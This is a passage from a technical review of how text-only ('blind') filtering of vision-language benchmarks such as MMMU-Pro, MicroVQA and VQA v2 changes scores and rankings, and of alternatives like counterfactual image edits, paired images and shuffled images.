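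In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42, a co-author of the paper by Chandak and colleagues, argues that even if no current model exploits a shortcut, developers will start to optimise for the benchmark once it becomes popular. The easiest way to raise the score may then be to learn the shortcut, and researchers could draw wrong conclusions about which training methods improve the ability being tested. This is a good reason to look for learnable patterns before releasing a benchmark, while the questions are still easy to change. However, the fact that a different model could do well without the video after special training does not justify dismissing the score of a model such as GPT-5.2.

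## What filtering does to scores and rankings

Filtering can change both a model's score and its rank among other models. Some of these changes occur because the remaining questions test vision better, but others occur because of how the filter selects questions or because so few remain.

### Three models before and after B-Clean

B-Clean deletes every question that any model in the comparison answers correctly without images. The evaluator then scores all the models, with images, on the remaining questions. Asadi and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro. The filter kept 428 of 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA.

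The table gives the models' accuracy with images. The scores on the deleted questions follow from the scores on all questions and on the remaining ones. For comparison, the last column shows the visual gain on the full benchmark.

| Benchmark | Model | All questions | Deleted questions | Remaining questions | Visual gain, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 79% | 67.1% | 28 points |
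| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 68% | 68.2% | 18 points |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 84% | 72.8% | 36 points |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 74% | 41.1% | 22 points |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 75% | 39.1% | 17 points |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 87% | 52.3% | 40 points |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 75% | 15.4% | 18 points |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 76% | 22.1% | 19 points |
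| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 82% | 23.2% | 37 points |

Eight of the nine scores fell by 8 to 46 points. The effect was largest on MicroVQA, where 94% of GPT-5.1's correct answers with images were to questions that at least one model had also answered correctly without images. These questions made up 77% of the benchmark.

Gemini-3-Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks after filtering, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped second and third place on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. Asadi and colleagues see this as consistent with their view that text shortcuts had partly inflated the original rankings. However, the two models now differ by only about 5 of 428 questions on MMMU-Pro and 10 of 514 on MedXpertQA-MM.

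To test such a difference, one can count the questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. If the models were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that answered each of these questions correctly. On MMMU-Pro, the strongest possible evidence for Gemini-2.5-Pro would be a split of 5 to 0. Equally good models would produce a split that uneven in 1 of 16 comparisons, which falls short of the usual standard of 1 in 20. On MedXpertQA-MM, the difference would meet the standard only if just one model was right on no more than 20 questions. If the two models' results were unrelated, there would be about 250 such questions. The original order on MedXpertQA-MM was no more certain, since it rested on 8 of 2,000 questions.

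On the full MMMU-Pro, by contrast, GPT-5.1 led Gemini-2.5-Pro by 8 points, far too much to be luck. It led by 11 points on the deleted questions but trailed by about a point on the remaining ones. The difference between those two gaps is roughly three times its standard error if the two models' mistakes are unrelated, so the filter probably removed most of the lead. The result supports calling the two models about equal on the remaining questions, but not calling Gemini-2.5-Pro better.

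Text shortcuts don't explain why GPT-5.1 lost its lead. Gemini-2.5-Pro had a slightly higher blind score on MMMU-Pro, so removing the shortcuts should have lowered its score at least as much. GPT-5.1 is also about 10 points ahead on visual gain, which corrects for blind ability too. Filtering may have changed the mix of subjects or the difficulty of the images in Gemini-2.5-Pro's favor.

Small samples are a general problem for comparisons after filtering. Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025) consider the 1,042 questions in their microscopy benchmark, MicroVQA, enough to compare overall scores, but warn that statistical power becomes limited on subsets. On the 240 questions that B-Clean left, the 95% margin of error for a score of 20% is about 5 percentage points either way.

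### How a model can score below chance with the image

GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, which is lower than random guessing would be likely to score. Asadi and colleagues describe the questions as having options A to E, which would give a chance rate of 20%. But Burgess and colleagues report a random baseline of 22.0%, so some questions must have fewer than five options. If all have either four or five, about 40% have four. The filter removes four-option questions slightly more often because they are easier to guess, but this would barely change the chance rate.

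A guesser with an expected accuracy of 22% would get about 53 of the 240 questions right. GPT-5.1 got 37 right, and a guesser would get 37 or fewer only about once in 100 attempts. The other two models got about 53 and 56 right, which is close to chance.

The likely cause is that B-Clean keeps only questions that all three models got wrong without the image. When the image doesn't help, a model may repeat the answer it gave without the image, which is certain to be wrong.

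Suppose a model can work out the answer from the image on a share v of the remaining questions. On a share r of the others, it repeats its blind answer, and on the rest it makes a fresh guess at chance rate c. Its score is then

v + (1 − v)(1 − r)c.

With c = 22%, very different values of v and r can produce GPT-5.1's score of 15.4%. The model may have read no answers from the images and repeated its blind answer on 30% of the questions, or it may have read the answer from the image on 10% of the questions and repeated its blind answer on 73% of the rest. If it always repeated its blind answer when the image did not help, v would be 15.4%.

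A second run without images, on only the remaining questions, would help to separate these cases. The blind score from the first run is zero because of how the questions were selected, but Asadi and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves some randomness in the answers, so the models would probably get some of the 240 questions right in a second run. If GPT-5.1 scored about 15% again, this time without the images, there would be no sign that the images had helped it. On the filtered MMMU-Pro, where guessing would score about 25% and the models scored between 67% and 73%, the images almost certainly helped.

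### Comparing filtered scores with those of other models

The same selection effect makes it misleading to compare a model used in the filtering with one that was not. A benchmark might, for example, consist of four-option questions whose text contains no clues to the answers. Models A and B can each answer half of the questions from the image. They guess on the other half, and each gives the same guess with and without the image.

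| | Questions left | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Filter using A's blind answers | 75% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Filter using both models' blind answers | 56% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

If the filter deletes questions based only on A's answers, it removes all of A's lucky guesses but leaves B with its usual share. B then scores 12.5 points higher, although the models are equally good. In general, this unearned lead is (1 − v)rc, which is largest on benchmarks where models can use few of the images. If both models could answer 90% of the questions from the image, B's lead would be at most 2.5 points.

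A held-out model may also answer some of the remaining questions from text cues that the filtering models missed. Detecting this requires a blind run of that model.

For these reasons, Asadi and colleagues warn against treating B-Clean scores as absolute measures or comparing them with the scores of models outside the group. To add a fourth model, an evaluator has to run it without images, delete the questions it answers correctly and recalculate every score. Even random guessing would remove about 53 of the 240 remaining MicroVQA questions. This makes B-Clean awkward for a public leaderboard, where new models arrive every month and older ones may no longer be available.

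Filtering can also treat the models used in it unequally. A model that refuses to answer without an image causes no questions to be removed, so it keeps all its lucky guesses on the test with images. In effect, it has the same advantages as a held-out model.

### Whether filtering is unfair to the model that does it

The most thorough study of this question predates current vision-language models and concerns text. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) adapted AFLite, a filter that deletes the items simple classifiers predict most easily, so that it changed only the evaluation data. They tested 18 language models, from small versions of BERT to much larger DeBERTa models, on four datasets. SNLI and MNLI test natural language inference, and the other two contain multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

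The researchers filtered the evaluation set with each of the 18 models in turn, then scored separately trained copies of all 18 on the remaining questions. They repeated the training and filtering three times and averaged the results.

Stronger filters generally lowered all the scores. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI evaluation set. After filtering with the strongest DeBERTa model, no model scored above 45%, while guessing among the three labels gives 33%. With so many models in a narrow range, a few items could change a model's rank, and the order varied with the choice of filter.

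When a model's own base model did the filtering, the model almost always fell in the ranking, often by several places. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall. No model rose. Random reshuffling would have moved some models up, so Phang and colleagues had good grounds for concluding that filtering with a base model puts the model built from it at a disadvantage.

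This disadvantage is probably smaller for blind filters. Unlike AFLite, they keep the questions that a model can answer only with the image, so a model that interprets images well can still score highly.

Phang and colleagues also found that strong filters left a higher proportion of items on which people disagree. In the full MNLI evaluation set, an average of 88.5% of the five annotators' labels for an item agreed, compared with 73.2% after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking therefore depended heavily on ambiguous, mislabelled or unusually difficult items. The researchers suggest that combining several different models might make a filter fairer, but don't expect it to solve this problem, because it occurred with every filter they tried.

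A similar pattern appears in ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool a particular model, which was RoBERTa-Large in the second and third rounds. On items from those rounds, most other models scored at about chance, while RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below it, much as GPT-5.1 did on the filtered MicroVQA.

### Evidence from MicroVQA on related models

Phang and colleagues tested models that shared a base model with the filter, not more distant relatives. The construction of MicroVQA offers some evidence about models from the same developer. Biologists wrote the original questions and answers, and a language model turned them into multiple-choice questions. Many of these were easy to answer without the image, so Burgess and colleagues used a program called RefineBot to rewrite them:

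1. GPT-4o answers the question without the image and explains its reasoning.
2. If the answer is correct, GPT-4o describes the strategy that made this possible.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the question and the wrong options to block that strategy.
4. GPT-4o checks that the new version still has the same meaning as the original.
5. The cycle repeats until the model no longer finds the answer, the check fails or the program reaches a limit.

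Claude 3.5 Sonnet also answered the questions, to avoid building the benchmark around the weaknesses of GPT-4o alone. The biologists then checked the finished questions. The table gives the accuracy of seven models with the images, before and after the rewriting.

| Model | Role in rewriting | Before | After | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Took part | 79.7% | 46.8% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Smaller model from the same developer | 75.6% | 46.2% | 39.0% |
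| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Took part | 82.2% | 51.7% | 37.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Smaller model from the same developer | 77.3% | 47.1% | 39.0% |
| o1 | None, but from the same developer as GPT-4o | 81.6% | 52.8% | 35.3% |
| Pixtral-Large | None | 80.1% | 49.8% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | None | 79.1% | 51.1% | 35.4% |

Burgess and colleagues conclude that the process created a small bias against the two models that took part in it and their smaller versions. The average relative drop in score was 39.1% for these four models and 36.2% for the other three. The evidence of bias is fairly good for GPT-4o, which also did the rewriting. It fell from fourth to sixth place and lost 32.9 points, while o1, Pixtral-Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost between 28.0 and 30.3.

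The case is weaker for the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took part but dropped less than Pixtral-Large, which did not take part. OpenAI's o1 had the smallest drop, even though it comes from the same company as GPT-4o. Being related to a model in the loop may matter less than taking part, although seven models are too few to settle the question. RefineBot also rewrote questions instead of deleting them, which gives a model more opportunity to write questions that mislead it.

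### A held-out model in the traffic-video study

Korkut and colleagues tested filters on a held-out model, using two benchmarks of questions about traffic accidents. MM-AU has five options per question and always asks for the cause of the accident, so any clue in the text has to come from the options. VRU-Accident has four options per question and covers accidents involving pedestrians and cyclists.

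Their filter gives each question a shortcut score,

S = T − V.

T measures how strongly three text-only models favour the correct answer, taking their confidence into account. V measures how much adding the video moves two vision-language models towards that answer. A high S means that the text helped and the video added little. With a threshold of 0.1, the filter kept 836 of 2,453 questions in MM-AU and 4,088 of 6,000 in VRU-Accident.

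Neither part of the combined score worked well alone on MM-AU. Filtering by T never produced a positive visual gain at any threshold. Filtering by V increased the gain sharply but left few questions and raised blind scores. The table shows the results of the combined score on MM-AU, where the chance rate is 20%.

| Model | Part in the filter | Blind score, before | Blind score, after | Visual gain, before | Visual gain, after |
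|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Used for T | 51.5% | 18.7% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Used for T | 46.6% | 19.5% | – | – |
| Mistral-7B | Used for T | 33.9% | 11.6% | – | – |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Used for V | 60.3% | 39.2% | −9.5 points | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Used for V | 54.8% | 39.4% | −7.0 points | 6.5 points |
| InternVL2.5-8B | None | 52.1% | 33.1% | −1.8 points | 5.1 points |
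| LLaVA-OneVision | None | 45.7% | 30.4% | −0.2 points | 7.4 points |

The three text-only models all scored below chance after filtering. The held-out model, LLaVA-OneVision, scored 30.4% without the video, so the text still contained usable clues. A reader who saw only the text-only models' results might have missed this.

On MM-AU, the visual gain rose by 12 to 13 points for the two models used to calculate V and by 7 to 8 points for the two vision-language models that were not. On VRU-Accident, it rose by 14 to 16 points for the first pair and 12 to 13 points for the second. Some of the improvement for the filtering models may therefore be a selection effect, although on MM-AU they also started from lower gains. Most of the improvement also appeared in the models that had no influence on the filter, which is much better evidence that the filter works.

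The improvement came partly from deleting questions that the held-out model answered less accurately with the video than without it. Its results before and after filtering imply that it answered about 64% of the deleted VRU-Accident questions correctly without the video and only 50% with it. Deleting them raised its accuracy with the video from 63.0% to 69.3%. If those questions had wrong reference answers, the benchmark is better without them. But if the models misread the videos, filtering removed evidence of a weakness that the benchmark should reveal. Korkut and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that V depends on what the current models can see rather than on what a question requires in principle.

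The study also compares the shortcut score with two filters that either keep or delete each question. One deletes a question if more than one of four text-only models answers it correctly. The other, B-Clean, uses the blind answers of the same two vision-language models that supply V. For B-Clean, the paper reports that the held-out model's visual gain was −19.91 points on MM-AU and −10.65 points on VRU-Accident. These figures contradict the accuracies in the same comparison, which imply gains of about +8.6 and +30.6 points.

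| Filter | MM-AU | VRU-Accident |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2 points | 12.9 points |
| Shortcut score | 7.4 points | 25.5 points |
| B-Clean, gain as reported | −19.9 points | −10.7 points |
| B-Clean, gain recalculated from accuracies | about 8.6 points | about 30.6 points |

The error matters because the negative gains seem to support the paper's argument that yes/no filters discard questions on which the video helps. If the accuracies are right, B-Clean gave the held-out model a slightly larger gain than the shortcut score on MM-AU and a clearly larger one on VRU-Accident. The argument could still be correct, because B-Clean certainly deletes some sound questions due to lucky guesses, and a percentage gain can rise even when a filter removes many questions on which the video helps. But the comparison is no evidence that the shortcut score keeps more of these questions.

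Korkut and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.1 after looking at how different thresholds affected blind scores and visual gains on the same two benchmarks, so this threshold may look better on those benchmarks than on new ones.

Further training can also undo some of the effect of filtering. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on traffic-accident data raised its accuracy on the filtered MM-AU questions from 45.8% to 47.4% with the video and from 39.4% to 44.0% without it. The gain from seeing the video therefore fell from 6.5 to 3.4 points. A second round of training, in which the model learned to prefer better answers over worse ones, raised the gain to 6.9 points.

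### Testing whether a ranking holds for new models

Testing one held-out model can show whether a filter's effect on scores carries over to a model that wasn't used for filtering, but not whether the ranking of such models stays the same. Checking the ranking would require filtering with one group of models and ranking a second group on the benchmark before and after.

After a blind filter and other cleaning, *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* shrinks the benchmarks further by choosing questions that separate strong models from weak ones. To test this step, the researchers randomly split 30 models into two groups of 15, chose the questions using one group and ranked the other. They did this 20 times. With about 5% of the questions left in each category, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.925 with those on the larger sets, where 1 would mean an identical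 order.

We can learn little about the blind filter from this result, because the larger sets had already gone through it. The paper gives no correlation between the rankings before and after the blind filter. Comparing them for the same 30 models would require no new runs with images, since the researchers already had the models' scores on every question.

The researchers also split the models by age, using the 15 oldest to choose questions and then ranking the newer ones. This would be a more realistic test of a blind filter, because newer models may know more and recognise patterns that older ones missed. Burgess and colleagues expected newer models to do this on MicroVQA. They proposed rerunning RefineBot with a newer model whenever one learned to exploit new shortcuts, and releasing the result as MicroVQA-2. Scores on the two versions would not be comparable, so evaluators would have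 to retest the older models.

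## What it means when both models answer correctly

A correct blind answer does not show that the full model ignored the image. Suppose a question asks for the colour of a toilet in a photo. The blind baseline answers "white" because most toilets are white. The full model may give the same answer for the same reason, or because it has read the colour from the photo.

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) explains why no blind run can show whether the full model relied on the text alone. If the blind model was trained separately, its success shows that the text contains useful information, but the full model may not use that information. If the blind model is the full model without its image, it is getting a kind of input that was rare in its training, and it may behave differently than it does with an image.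 A more direct test is to change the image and check whether the full model's answer changes.

### Editing the context

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) ran this test on natural language inference, where the withheld part is text. They used SNLI and a related dataset, δ-SNLI, which adds a third sentence and asks whether it makes the hypothesis more or less likely. For example, learning that a man in a restaurant is browsing a menu makes it less likely that he is already eating. For each dataset, they trained one RoBERTa model on the full input and another on the last sentence alone. The partial-input models scored 70% on SNLI and 65% on δ-SNLI, while the full models scored 91% and 82%.

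The researchers then selected test items that either the partial-input model or a simple word-counting classifier had answered correctly. They rewrote the context of each item so that the correct answer changed, and left the last sentence unchanged. In one SNLI item, the premise put a girl and her ox in a green field, which contradicted the hypothesis that she was riding it in a desert. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. One researcher edited 300 items from each dataset, and the other labelled the results without seeing the original or intended answers. Their agreement was substantial (kappa of 0.78 for SNLI and 0.76 for δ-SNLI).

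A model that relied only on the unedited sentence would give the same answer as before the edit, so any answer that had been right would now be wrong. The table shows how often the full model gave the new correct answer on SNLI, where "entailment" means that the hypothesis follows from the premise.

| Original answer | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
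| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%, and the two kinds of edit in δ-SNLI gave 75% and 76%. A blind-only filter would delete most of these items, yet the full model's answer followed the context on about three quarters of them.

When the correct label changed from neutral to entailment, the model got only 21 of 50 items right (42%), though Srikanth and Rudinger describe accuracy on the edited items as consistently above 70%. With so few items, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the model may have done no better than guessing among three labels. A model that has learned to treat an added purpose as a sign of "neutral", the pattern that Gururangan and colleagues found in SNLI, might keep that answer even when the new premise supports the added purpose.

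A model can answer an edited item incorrectly without having ignored the edit. It may have switched to the wrong label, or the new premise may have been harder to interpret than the original. A second set of edits that left the correct answer unchanged would have helped measure that difficulty.

Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input score is a warning sign that a full model might be ignoring the context, but not proof that it is.

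### The answer depends on the task and the data

Writing edits by hand limits the size of such a study, so Elazar and colleagues automated the process. They replaced one part of the input with the same part of a randomly chosen item, which let them test ten datasets. For instance, a hypothesis about an office might get a premise about a river. Because the two are unrelated, a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should switch to "neutral". Attentiveness is the share of such answers that change. The table gives its range across the models trained on each dataset.

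| Dataset | Task | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | Natural language inference | 97–100% |
| MNLI | Natural language inference | 47–82% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Questions about a passage | 98–100% |
| NLVR2 | True or false statements about two images | 93–96% |
| VQA v2 | Questions about an image | 64–65% |

The figures for the last two datasets come from swapping images. A high partial-input score did not predict low attentiveness. On MNLI, partial-input models scored 20 to 30 points above the most-common-label baseline, and the full models were often inattentive. On the reading comprehension datasets, partial-input models scored 32 to 71 points above the baseline, but the full models still changed more than 95% of their answers. When the partial-input score was close to the baseline, the full models were nearly always attentive.

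Ordinary accuracy did not indicate attentiveness either. T5-large, a language model trained on MNLI, scored 89.3% and changed 71.5% of its answers. After training that included randomly mismatched pairs labelled "neutral", it still scored 89.3% but changed 99.7% of its answers. GPT-3 became less attentive as it became more accurate. It scored 53.7% on MNLI and changed 93% of its answers with no worked examples in the prompt, but scored 77.4% and changed 62% with three sets of examples. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised MNLI items in training.

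The result for VQA v2 is better than it looks, because the correct answer sometimes stays the same when the image changes. For example, the answer to "Is there a dog?" is "no" for most photos. In a hand check of 25 questions with swapped images, the old answer was still correct for 4. If that share is typical, a model that always used the image would change only about 84% of its answers. The table shows 64 to 65%, so roughly 20% of all answers would then be ones that should have changed but did not.

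Random replacement is also an easy test. An unrelated passage shares few words with the question, so a model could pass by comparing words without understanding either text. The method did not work for SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions with similar people and scenes. Only 70% of the random pairs in a hand check were neutral, so the researchers left the dataset out.

### Whether prior knowledge is a shortcut

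These experiments concern what a model does, but the argument for deleting a question can also rest on the question itself, whether or not the model looked at the image. Brown and colleagues take this position. They call a pattern a shortcut if it makes the image redundant in a task meant to measure visual understanding, whether the pattern comes from nature or from how someone built the benchmark.

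Brown and colleagues give the example of a question about the height of a refrigerator in an image. As with the dishwashers in VSI-Bench, a model can give a good estimate from the usual size, about 150 to 180 cm. They accept that this is real knowledge about the world, and that it may be useful to know that lamps are often near desks. But they still count such knowledge as a shortcut if it is enough to answer the question.

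Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, defend the use of prior knowledge, arguing that people leave much of the context unsaid, so anyone interpreting language needs sensible defaults. Asked who is president of the United States, a reader in 2022 would assume the question was about the present and answer "Joe Biden". If the context were the first season of *The West Wing*, the right answer would be "Josiah Bartlet". A good interpreter uses the default unless the context calls for something else. Schwartz and Stanovsky count VQA v2 and adversarial filtering among the methods that remove such defaults from data.

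Their argument is about training data, and only part of it carries over to tests with images. They show that if designers balance every combination of features in a text, nothing remains for a model to learn. A blind filter does not remove all the signal, since the answer can still depend on the image. Deleting a test item also leaves the model's knowledge intact, but it removes the reward for using that knowledge well, which matters if good perception depends on it.

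Research on human perception suggests that it does. When sight and another sense conflict, people give more weight to the more reliable one, often in nearly the proportions that probability theory recommends. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested whether models do something similar. They gave four small open models 2,765 questions, each with an image that supported one answer and a passage that supported another. They then blurred the images and replaced words in the passages to different degrees, and compared the models' preferences with this formula:

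preference = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

The preference is the logarithm of the odds between the two answers. The term π₀ is the model's preference given only the question. The terms e_T and e_V are how much the passage alone and the image alone shift that preference, and the two β values are weights.

The researchers fitted the weights on cases in which at most one source was degraded, then predicted the cases in which both were. The formula explained 80 to 86% of the variation in preferences for three models and 69% for the fourth. A rule that followed the more confident source explained 45 to 61%. The models therefore seem to blend their sources, but not ideally, because fixing both weights at 1, as an unbiased observer would, gave clearly worse predictions.

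In the formula, the model's preference given an image and no passage is π₀ + e_V. A correct blind answer indicates that π₀ favours the right answer but does not measure e_V, so the image may have added nothing or turned a weak preference into near certainty.

None of this shows that models give the right weight to linguistic associations and to the image. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reviews evidence that some models answer from linguistic associations even when the image contradicts them, and that a model can contain useful visual information without using it.

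### What remains after the white toilets are gone

The VQA v2 question "What color is the toilet?" is an example of what *DatBench* calls visual stereotypicality. A blind model correctly answers "white", and the filter deletes the item. If the photo shows a pink toilet, the blind answer is wrong and the filter keeps the item, so the filtered benchmark asks this question only about toilets with unusual colors.

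An invented example shows how this can reverse a comparison. A benchmark has 100 photos of toilets, of which 90 are white. Half the photos of white toilets and half the others are clear, and the models always read the colour correctly in these. The rest are dim, and the models correctly judge whether the toilet is white 80% of the time. One model relies only on what it sees. The other also takes into account that 90% of toilets are white. When a dim photo seems to show another colour, the odds are still 9 to 4 in favour of white, so the second model answers "white" for every dim photo.

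| | All 100 photos | 90 white toilets | 10 other toilets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that combines photo and prior knowledge | 95% | 100% | 50% |
| Model that relies on the photo alone | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Blind twin that always answers "white" | 90% | 100% | 0% |

The model that combines both sources is better on all the photos, but it trails by 40 points on the 10 other toilets, the only photos the blind-only rule keeps. Both results are correct. The score on all the photos measures how often a model would be right about ordinary photos, while the filtered score measures how well it notices exceptions. A safety inspector might care more about exceptions, but a reader of the filtered score should know that this is what it measures. Even the model that relies on the photo alone has a visual gain of zero when measured against this blind twin.

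Some deleted items don't raise this problem. *DatBench* also cites a question about how many times the digit 2 appears in the numbers from 1 to 30. No image could change that answer, so the item cannot test vision, whereas a photo could change the answer to the toilet question. A blind filter treats the two alike because it checks only whether the blind answer was correct.

One alternative is to keep both common and rare cases and score them separately. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) did this in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* with GQA, a large set of questions about photos. They grouped questions by context, such as the colour of roses, and counted an answer as rare if it occurred no more than 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group. They consider rare answers the better test of reasoning, but they object to artificial test sets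 that don't reflect how often things occur in the world.

Scoring rare and common answers separately can reveal differences that overall accuracy doesn't show. Kervadec and colleagues trained the same type of model on a balanced version of the data and on the full, unbalanced version. Overall accuracy was similar, at 60.7% and 59.8% respectively. For rare answers, under the strictest definition in that comparison, accuracy was 24.6% after balanced training and 18.3% after unbalanced training. This method needs no new images, but it requires enough similar questions to establish which answers are rare. It also does not show whether a correct common answer came from the image.

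### Balanced image pairs

To find out whether the model that sees the image is using it, a designer can keep the question and change the image. *Yin and Yang* (2015) did this with yes/no questions about clip-art scenes. Nearly every question in the dataset has two closely related scenes, one where the answer is "yes" and one where it is "no". Clip art makes such pairs fairly easy to create because someone can move or remove a single object.

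Goyal and colleagues extended the idea to photographs for VQA v2. Since they could not edit the photos in this way, they showed crowd workers the 24 images in the collection most similar to each original. The workers chose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new image.

As in other paired benchmarks, a blind model that gives the same answer for both images in a pair can be right about only one of them, but average accuracy does not show this well. On the balanced data, the question-only model fell from 48.2% to 41.4% and the best full model from 60.4% to 54.2%, so the gain from seeing the image stayed at 12 to 13 points. The similar drops are consistent with the full model having relied on the same patterns as the blind one.

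The pairs are more informative when a model gets credit only for answering correctly on both images. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) used this measure on the clip-art dataset. A model that always gives the most common answer is right on about half of the individual images but never on both images in a pair. Tossing a coin for each image would still get a quarter of the pairs right.

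Unlike deletion, pair scoring shows whether a model that correctly answers "white" for one photo would have answered "pink" for another. It also keeps the ordinary cases in the benchmark. However, building VQA v2 this way required a lot of new data, about 479,000 additional images with ten answers each. Workers could find no suitable partner image for 22% of the questions, often because the alternative was rare, such as a banana that is not yellow. The method therefore has gaps where prior knowledge is strongest. In about 9% of cases, the most common new answer was the same as the old one.

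Blind filtering can break up these pairs. Suppose the same question about a toilet's color is asked of two photos, one showing a white toilet and the other a pink one. A blind model that answers "white" both times gets the first item right, so the filter deletes that item and keeps the second. An evaluator then can't check whether the model being tested would have answered differently for a white toilet.

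### Look-alike images in geometry

Similar photographs may differ in many ways, but a geometry diagram can be changed more precisely. *The Role of Visual Modality in Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents HC-M3D, a benchmark of 1,851 multiple-choice items. For 429 questions, annotators supplied a second diagram that looks much like the first but changes the correct answer. In one case, they swapped the positions of two labelled corners. GPT-4o correctly found an angle of 97 degrees in the first diagram but incorrectly gave the same answer for the second.

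The researchers had reason to doubt that models used the diagrams. In the final, mathematical stage of training, they gave mathematical vision-language models the correct images, shuffled images or no images. Average scores on five mathematics benchmarks changed by less than four points. When they did the same with general image questions, accuracy fell much more. On VQA v2, it fell from 79.2% to 60.8% without images and to 46.2% with shuffled ones.

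The table shows results for the paired diagrams in HC-M3D. Lower values in the right-hand column are better, because the two diagrams in a pair always have different correct answers.

| Model | Single diagrams correct | Both diagrams correct | Same answer for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.8% | 19.1% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2-VL, largest version | 48.3% | 20.3% | 51.5% |
| InternVL2, 8B | 38.3% | 16.6% | 34.0% |
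| MathLLaVA | 37.2% | 8.4% | 75.3% |

When GPT-4o answered correctly for one diagram, it also answered correctly for the other only 42% of the time (19.1/45.8). A blind filter can't measure this rate, because it never tests how the model answers when the diagram changes.

A model that repeats its answer may still have ignored the diagram, or it may have examined it and missed the difference. Liu and colleagues suspected the second and tried combining several image encoders. This improved results on general image questions but not on mathematics, so the cause remains unclear. The method also takes a lot of work because someone has to draw each new diagram and check its answer, which the researchers give as the reason for the benchmark's small size.

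### Shuffled images

Shuffling pairs each question with an image from another item, so no new images are needed. In *EngIntervene*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) used this method on a benchmark of 3,229 questions about engineering drawings, diagrams and photographs. They tested five models with the correct images, without images, and with images from other questions of the same type in the same branch of engineering. The table gives the scores on 240 questions about proposed design changes, such as whether a modification solves a problem without causing a new one. A language model graded the answers against a list of criteria and gave partial credit.

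| Model | Correct image | No image | Wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4-31B-IT | 51.3% | 51.3% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 52.1% | 46.9% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 49.0% | 46.5% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.0% | 49.0% | 39.9% |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 45.6% | 42.0% | 39.5% |

Gemma scores almost the same with the correct image as with none, so its visual gain is close to zero. The images still affect its answers, since a wrong image cuts its score nearly in half. The text of these questions often states the goal and the conditions that the design must meet, so a model can get much of the credit without the image. Gains on some questions may also have cancelled losses on others.

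How much a model gains from the correct image is a poor guide to how much a wrong image hurts it. Qwen3.6-27B and MiMo gained 2.6 and 3.5 points from the correct image. A wrong image lowered Qwen's score by 19.5 points compared with no image, but MiMo's by only 2.5. The drop was especially large on questions about how the parts of a system connect, where the five models averaged 26.7% without images and 10.7% with wrong ones. The models described irrelevant components from the wrong image and lost points for these errors.

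Shuffling takes by far the least work of these tests, since it requires only another run on existing material. But a question with the wrong image may have no correct answer, so a drop in the score doesn't show that the model would have interpreted the right image correctly. A steady score is also ambiguous, because MiMo may have made little use of the images, or it may have detected the mismatch and sensibly answered from the text. Allowing models to report a mismatch, much as SQuAD 2.0 allows them to answer that a passage does not contain the answer, would help to distinguish these two cases.

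## What it means when a question survives

A question survives a blind filter when the blind twin gets it wrong, or when too few members of a panel get it right. Papers often conclude much more than that. *DatBench*, for example, describes the questions left by its blind filter as data "where visual reasoning is mandatory for success". That conclusion combines four claims:

1. This blind twin failed, on this run and with this prompt.
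2. No text-only model could work out the answer.
3. A model needs the image to find the reference answer.
4. A model needs to understand the image.

A blind run shows only that the twin failed. The other three claims are inferences, and each can be false even if the claims above it are true.

### From one blind model to all of them

Suppose 300 of 1,000 four-option items can be answered from a clue in their text, and the blind twin uses the clue to answer 200 of them. It guesses on the other 800 and gets 200 right, so the blind-only rule leaves 600 items. Of these, 75, or one in eight, still contain a clue that another model might use, and the twin's results don't show which ones.

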